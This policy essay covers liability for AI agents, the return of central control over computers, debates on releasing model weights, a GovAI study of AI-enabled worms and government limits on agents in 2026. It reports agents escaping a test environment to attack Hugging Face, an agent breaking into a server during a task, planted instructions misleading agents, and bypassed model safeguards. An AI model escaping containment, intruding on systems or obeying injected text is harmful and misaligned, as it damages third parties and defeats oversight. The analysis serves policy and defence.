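The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in Congress, would have a federal agency write standards for tamper-proof logs and for keeping an inventory of all the agents an organisation uses, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. They would also do little for homes, where people don't usually keep inventories of their programs or agents.

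### Harm that nobody chose

Knowing whose agent caused the harm does not necessarily identify a wrongdoer. Morris did not intend the damage his worm did, but intending it to enter other people's computers was enough to convict him. Someone who asks an agent to fix a login problem may intend neither the intrusion nor the damage. If the agent then breaks into another company's server to find a password, it has done something that would be a crime for a person, but no person may have had the intent required for a conviction.

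Legal experts see this as a gap in American law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warning that agents might do such things "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil courts, which have applied old principles to new technologies for centuries. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

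Strict liability matters because agents will cause some harm even when people are careful. Suppose everyone takes reasonable precautions and an agent does $500 of damage to a stranger once in every 10,000 tasks. Under negligence law, which requires proof of carelessness, the stranger gets nothing. Under strict liability, a provider could cover the cost by adding five cents to the price of each task. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne also questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for such cases.

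This solution is much harder to apply to downloaded weights, because there is no provider to collect the five cents. The developer may have published the file for free years earlier, and other people may have altered it since. The law could make the owner pay instead, as it often does when a dog with a history of biting injures someone. But many owners could not afford a large claim, so victims would be sure of payment only if owners had to buy insurance, as drivers do.

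Responsibility was easier to assign in a July 2026 incident because one company filled almost every role. OpenAI was testing advanced models when its agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, the company behind the model library. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation by METR, a research group that tests AI models (cited in DWT, 2026). No employee had chosen the attack, but OpenAI had developed the models, hosted them and set them running, so there was little doubt about which company was responsible. With a local agent, those roles may be split among a laboratory in China, volunteers in several countries and someone at home.

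Several members of Congress want to close the gap. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would amend the law used against Morris. Developers would be liable for hacking by their agents if they knew or should have known that the agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill would also cover people who operate agents recklessly, so unlike the three state laws, it could apply to someone running altered weights at home. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

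The White House would rather rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be liable for what they build. But lawsuits can provide that guarantee only if existing law makes creators liable, and Weil doubts that it does. As of early December, Congress had passed neither bill.

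## Restoring central control and what it costs

Liability gives a company or an owner a reason to prevent harm, but preventing it usually requires some control over the machine. Since the 1990s, employers, phone makers and online services have taken back much of the control that personal computers gave their owners. This made some attacks harder, but it also gave a few companies, and the governments that can pressure them, a say in what software everyone else may run.

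### How control returned

Employers were the first to restore central control, by having their staff manage accounts and settings centrally. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes how companies in the 1990s also put a firewall around the whole network and concentrated on keeping threats outside it. In 2003 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum to argue that this approach no longer worked. Employees worked from many places, partner companies needed access, and the machines inside the firewall were vulnerable to anyone who got past it.

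The Forum's campaign helped create "zero trust" systems, which check the user and the device at each request, even one from inside the building. These checks would stop a stranger's laptop, but probably not a misled agent using an employee's login on an approved laptop.

Home users got central control mostly by buying different devices. The iPhone went on sale in 2007 with no official way to install other companies' programs, and Apple opened its App Store a year later. The phone enforces Apple's choices with digital signatures:

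1. A developer sends a program to Apple, which reviews it.
2. If Apple approves, it computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
3. Before running the program, the phone checks the signature with a matching public key.
4. If anyone has altered the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the phone refuses to run it.

A signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. On systems that accept anyone's signature, it may not even reveal a real name. Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, joked that somebody could sign software as "Donald Duck". The protection on an iPhone comes from Apple's review and its power to withdraw approval later.

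Cloud services went further and moved the program itself off the owner's machine. Someone who reads email in a web browser uses software that the provider installs, repairs and can withdraw, much as a time-sharing user did in 1975.

### Malware on locked devices

The best evidence that locking devices helps comes from Android, where users can install apps from Google's store or from elsewhere. In its security review for 2018, Google, which has a commercial interest in its store, found harmful apps on 0.08 percent of phones that used only the store and on 0.68 percent of those that also installed apps from outside. The difference is more than eightfold, but some of it may come from the users themselves, since people who look for pirated games on obscure websites probably take other risks too.

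Nokia, which sells equipment for monitoring phone networks, reported in 2020 that Android devices made up about 27 percent of the infected devices it saw and iPhones less than 2 percent. Android phones outnumbered iPhones by nearly three to one worldwide, so an Android phone was perhaps five or six times as likely to be infected. Both comparisons suggest that locking devices reduces ordinary malware severalfold, though neither is an experiment.

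App reviewers can still miss malicious code. In 2015 Chinese developers unknowingly built apps with a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools, which inserted malicious code, and Apple approved the apps. *Zittrain's "The Future of the Internet"* (Daisey, 2008) reposts a Boing Boing review that had predicted such trouble and criticised Zittrain for taking appliance makers' security claims at face value. The review was too pessimistic about everyday malware but closer to the truth about skilled attackers. The Israeli company NSO sold governments spyware that could take over an iPhone through a message its owner never opened. Because the phone is locked down, its owner also has fewer ways to look for the spyware.

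### Zittrain's warning

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, thought that people would eventually lose the open PC because of insecurity. He developed the argument in the 2006 article and in a 2008 book, *The Future of the Internet*. Its central term is "generativity", a technology's capacity to let large numbers of unconnected people build new things on it without permission.

1. A PC is generative because its owner can run anybody's code.
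2. For the same reason, its owner can be tricked into running harmful code, whichever company made the operating system.
3. As attacks get worse, buyers start to prefer stability. They choose appliances that run only what the maker allows, or PCs with similar restrictions.
4. Buyers give too little weight to inventions that don't exist yet, so they give up more than they realise.
5. The maker can still change the device after selling it, and courts and governments can therefore order changes too.

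Zittrain gave examples of the last step. In January 2001, just before the Super Bowl, the satellite company DirecTV broadcast a signal that disabled the altered cards some viewers used to watch without paying. Apple used an update to remove an iTunes feature that let people stream their music to others over the Internet. The same power can be used for surveillance. The FBI had a company turn a car's emergency-call system into a microphone, and in 2003 an American appeals court objected only because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working.

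Zittrain's *Law and Technology* (2009) calls the open era that began with the Apple II an anomaly. Much of what he expected has happened. Most people now own a phone that limits what they can install. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles over a rights dispute, and in 2017 Apple removed apps for evading censorship from its Chinese store. Zittrain also imagined a "license to code" that would start by requiring a verifiable identity. In August 2025 Google announced almost the same requirement for Android, beginning in four countries in September 2026, although it later promised a way for experienced users to opt out.

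His fear that central control would stifle invention by outsiders looks exaggerated. Independent developers filled the app stores, and Windows and Mac computers still run unapproved programs after a warning. In 2024 a European law made Apple accept rival app stores. People also probably bought smartphones much more for convenience than out of fear of viruses.

OpenClaw is evidence for both sides of this argument. Peter Steinberger released it without needing anyone's approval, and hundreds of thousands of people took an interest within months. It could hardly have started on an iPhone, because Apple prevents one app from freely controlling others. It is impossible to count the programs people never wrote because a phone would not have run them.

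Zittrain suggested giving PCs a "safe" mode for important work and an "experimental" mode for unfamiliar code. People who buy a separate Mac Mini for their AI agent make roughly the same separation.

### The quarrel over trusted computing

While phone makers were still designing their locks, Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft tried to add something similar to the PC. They formed an alliance in 1999 to develop a security chip, and in 2002 Microsoft announced a companion system for Windows called Palladium. As the computer starts, each piece of software takes a fingerprint of the next piece, records it in the chip, and then runs that piece. The chip can keep an encryption key locked unless the expected software is running. It can also send a signed report of the fingerprints to another computer, which is called remote attestation.

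Supporters of trusted computing wanted a chip in each PC to report what software was running, so that a bank could check that a virus had not altered a customer's machine. Ross Anderson and other critics pointed out that a film company or Microsoft could use the same report to refuse anyone whose software it disliked. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing". Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise in which owners could make the chip report whatever they chose. This would have protected owners from being shut out, but a bank could not have relied on the reports if a customer was dishonest.

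Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium but kept the chip. Windows Vista used it to protect encrypted disks, and Windows 11 requires it. The critics' worst fears have mostly not come true on PCs. One reason, which Zittrain noted in 2006, is that restrictions on copying are weak as long as owners can install another program that ignores them. On phones, however, some banking apps won't run if the owner has modified Android.

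Websites could use attestation to accept agents only from approved harnesses. This would keep out some compromised agents, but also any harness that a volunteer had written or an owner had improved. Attestation could also show which model weights an agent is using, but not whether the model will obey a planted instruction.

### Four policies for local AI

People who think about local AI now have similar disagreements about who should hold the weights of the strongest models and what an agent on a home computer should be free to do.

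One reason to keep the strongest models hosted is that a release is permanent. A company that waits can still release a model later, but once people have downloaded it, the company cannot recall it or stop them from removing its refusals. The number of possible attackers also matters. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that there are roughly 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers, compared with about five states of the highest skill. If a model enabled a quarter of 10,000 hackers to build a major worm, and only one in 1,000 of those wanted to, the world would have two or three new attackers. Hosting can therefore help even if the provider can't stop every spy agency. But the provider has to tell attackers from honest researchers and protect the weights from thieves, and it depends on rival laboratories not releasing an equally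 good model.

Others would release the weights after giving defenders a head start. A model that helps attackers find flaws can also help programmers find and repair them, so early access lets defenders repair the easily found flaws first. Everybody gets the model eventually, so it doesn't stay permanently with a few companies. The plan works only if defenders can find and repair most of the dangerous flaws in time and owners then install the repairs, so it wouldn't help an old router that nobody updates.

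Supporters of immediate release argue that capable attackers will build, steal or rent strong models anyway, so restrictions fall mainly on hospitals, volunteer software maintainers and researchers in countries that the provider's government distrusts. History gives this view some support. Amateurs stopped launching big worms after Microsoft improved Windows, even though programming tools remained available to everyone, and WannaCry came from secret attack code that a government agency had failed to protect. But immediate release leaves defenders little time, because a model's weights can spread around the world in a day and hardening Windows took years.

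Another policy would leave agents on people's own machines but change the harness to require signed skills, give new agents very little access, and install updates automatically. Most of the documented trouble with OpenClaw came from settings, skills and outdated versions, and similar measures have worked on PCs and phones. They could accompany any decision about weights. However, they would not stop an attacker who runs an altered harness, and someone has to hold the signing keys. If one company holds them, it becomes the gatekeeper that Zittrain feared. Letting owners choose among several reviewers would reduce this danger, but criminals could then persuade owners to trust a bad one.

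| Policy | Assumption about attackers | Assumption about defenders | Assumption about concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest models hosted | Many cannot build or steal an equivalent | Providers notice misuse | Providers and their governments will not abuse it |
| Release after a head start | They cannot get an equivalent sooner | They can repair the worst flaws in time | A temporary monopoly is tolerable |
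| Release openly and harden machines | The dangerous ones will have strong models anyway | Many more people can help, and fast enough | It is a greater danger than wider access |
| Restrict the local harness | They mostly exploit other people's agents | Safe defaults reach ordinary owners | The holders of signing keys can be kept in check |

### What local operation protects

Running a model at home has security benefits, most obviously privacy, that policymakers will miss if they consider only attackers. An agent that uses downloaded weights can sort medical letters without sending them to a provider, where an employee, an intruder or a court might read them. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The privacy benefit is smaller for an agent that browses the web and sends email, because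 it sends information out whichever model it uses.

Local models also keep working when the network or the provider's service is down. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for everyone. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which worried the government, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable returned on 30 June, but Mythos returned only for American organisations the government had approved.

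The models were only days old, so few people can have depended on them. But if the order had covered a model that had been in use for a year, agents around the world would have stopped working on the same afternoon. An owner with a weaker downloaded model as a spare could have carried on. The episode is also good evidence for central control, because the government could halt access to a model it considered dangerous, which it could not have done with downloaded weights.

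### GovAI's study of worms

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, which researches how to manage advanced AI, ask how much damage worms would do if AI gave more people the skill to write the attack code that major worms need. Their history uses a list of 17 worms, each publicly blamed for more than $800 million of damage.

| Years | Worms | Who launched them |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2004 | 13 | Individuals in eight cases, five of them uncertain; a group in one; unknown in four |
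| 2007 and 2008 | 2 | Organised groups |
| 2017 | 2 | North Korea (WannaCry) and Russia (NotPetya) |

Halstead and Righetti distrust the damage figures behind this list, such as $65 billion for a 2003 email worm, but accept the trend. They credit better email filters and patching for shutting out lone hackers. A change in motives may also have contributed, because criminals who want money gain little from a worm that attracts worldwide attention.

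NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion and WannaCry an estimated $1 billion. The NotPetya figure rests mainly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion among their customers. A rougher calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim, gives only $2.6 billion. The WannaCry figure is scaled up from the losses of England's health service, and its upper limit is about $4 billion. Both worms could have been much worse. WannaCry stopped encrypting most new victims after seven hours, when a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before doing damage, and NotPetya's designers had aimed it at Ukraine. Worst-case versions might have cost around $100 billion.

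In this account, lone hackers lack an "elite exploit", attack code that takes nearly full control of a machine over a network, needs no action by the victim and works on more than 10 million systems. North Korea and Russia got theirs from the National Security Agency leak and launched their worms within about two months.

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey security experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people replied in the summer of 2025 and 17 the following winter, including only four experts. The main question was about a scenario in which AI with open weights and no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of work.

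| Median forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion of damage, with no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance if AI supplied the skill | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage if AI supplied the skill | $67 billion | $33 billion |

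The increases are more informative than the amounts, because Halstead and Righetti themselves find the starting figures implausible. Those figures are much higher than the cost of data-destroying worms since 2009, which has been on the order of $1 billion a year. Their own model, which multiplies attackers' ability, willingness and likely damage, suggests that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

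In the first group of respondents, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that hosting a model with safeguards and giving defenders four months' early access would each reduce the risk compared with open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly the unskilled attackers, while more skilled attackers would get around the safeguards or steal the weights and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the eventual release would cancel most of the benefit.

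Later experience supports the doubts about four months. Closed models already lead downloadable ones at hacking by six to seven months, yet by November maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the flaws reported through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Many of those reports were recent, but much open-source software seems to lack people to fix the flaws rather than time.

The survey also predates a big improvement in AI's ability to write exploits. Given the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and its successor Claude Mythos produced 181. The median expert had expected AI to give moderately skilled hackers this ability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the study's summary (2032 and 2030 in its main text). Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative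 and cannot rule out that Mythos without safeguards would already give hackers this ability. If the usual lag holds, a downloadable model with comparable skill should appear around the end of 2026. However, specialists with large budgets produced Anthropic's results, and an amateur might do much worse.

### Government limits in 2026

Governments have so far restricted agents mainly on computers that they or their institutions manage. The US Senate lets its staff use three chatbots but bars tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, that can access internal drives, email or chats on their own, according to *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026). This rule removes most of the danger described in the OpenClaw cases, but it also removes most of what makes agents useful.

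In October the Department of Homeland Security barred civilian agencies from buying or using products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek because sensitive data might reach Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*). That danger is much greater with DeepSeek's hosted service than when an agency runs the model on its own server, where it can block outgoing connections.

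China acted earlier and more broadly. In March its authorities warned government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several of these organizations had to report existing copies to their superiors so that they could be checked and possibly removed. For some employees the ban extended to personal phones on the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). The national vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank also issued a warning (Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*).

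In June China adopted its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which gives each agent a "digital ID card". The standard is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses will use agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that agents were still spreading through farms, factories and offices in late November, though Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in reporting success.

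Many Chinese users now get a modified version of OpenClaw. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* describes how ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu launched versions that use state-approved Chinese models and keep the data within the Communist Party's reach. These versions may protect users better from strangers' malicious skills, but they leave users less protected from the state.
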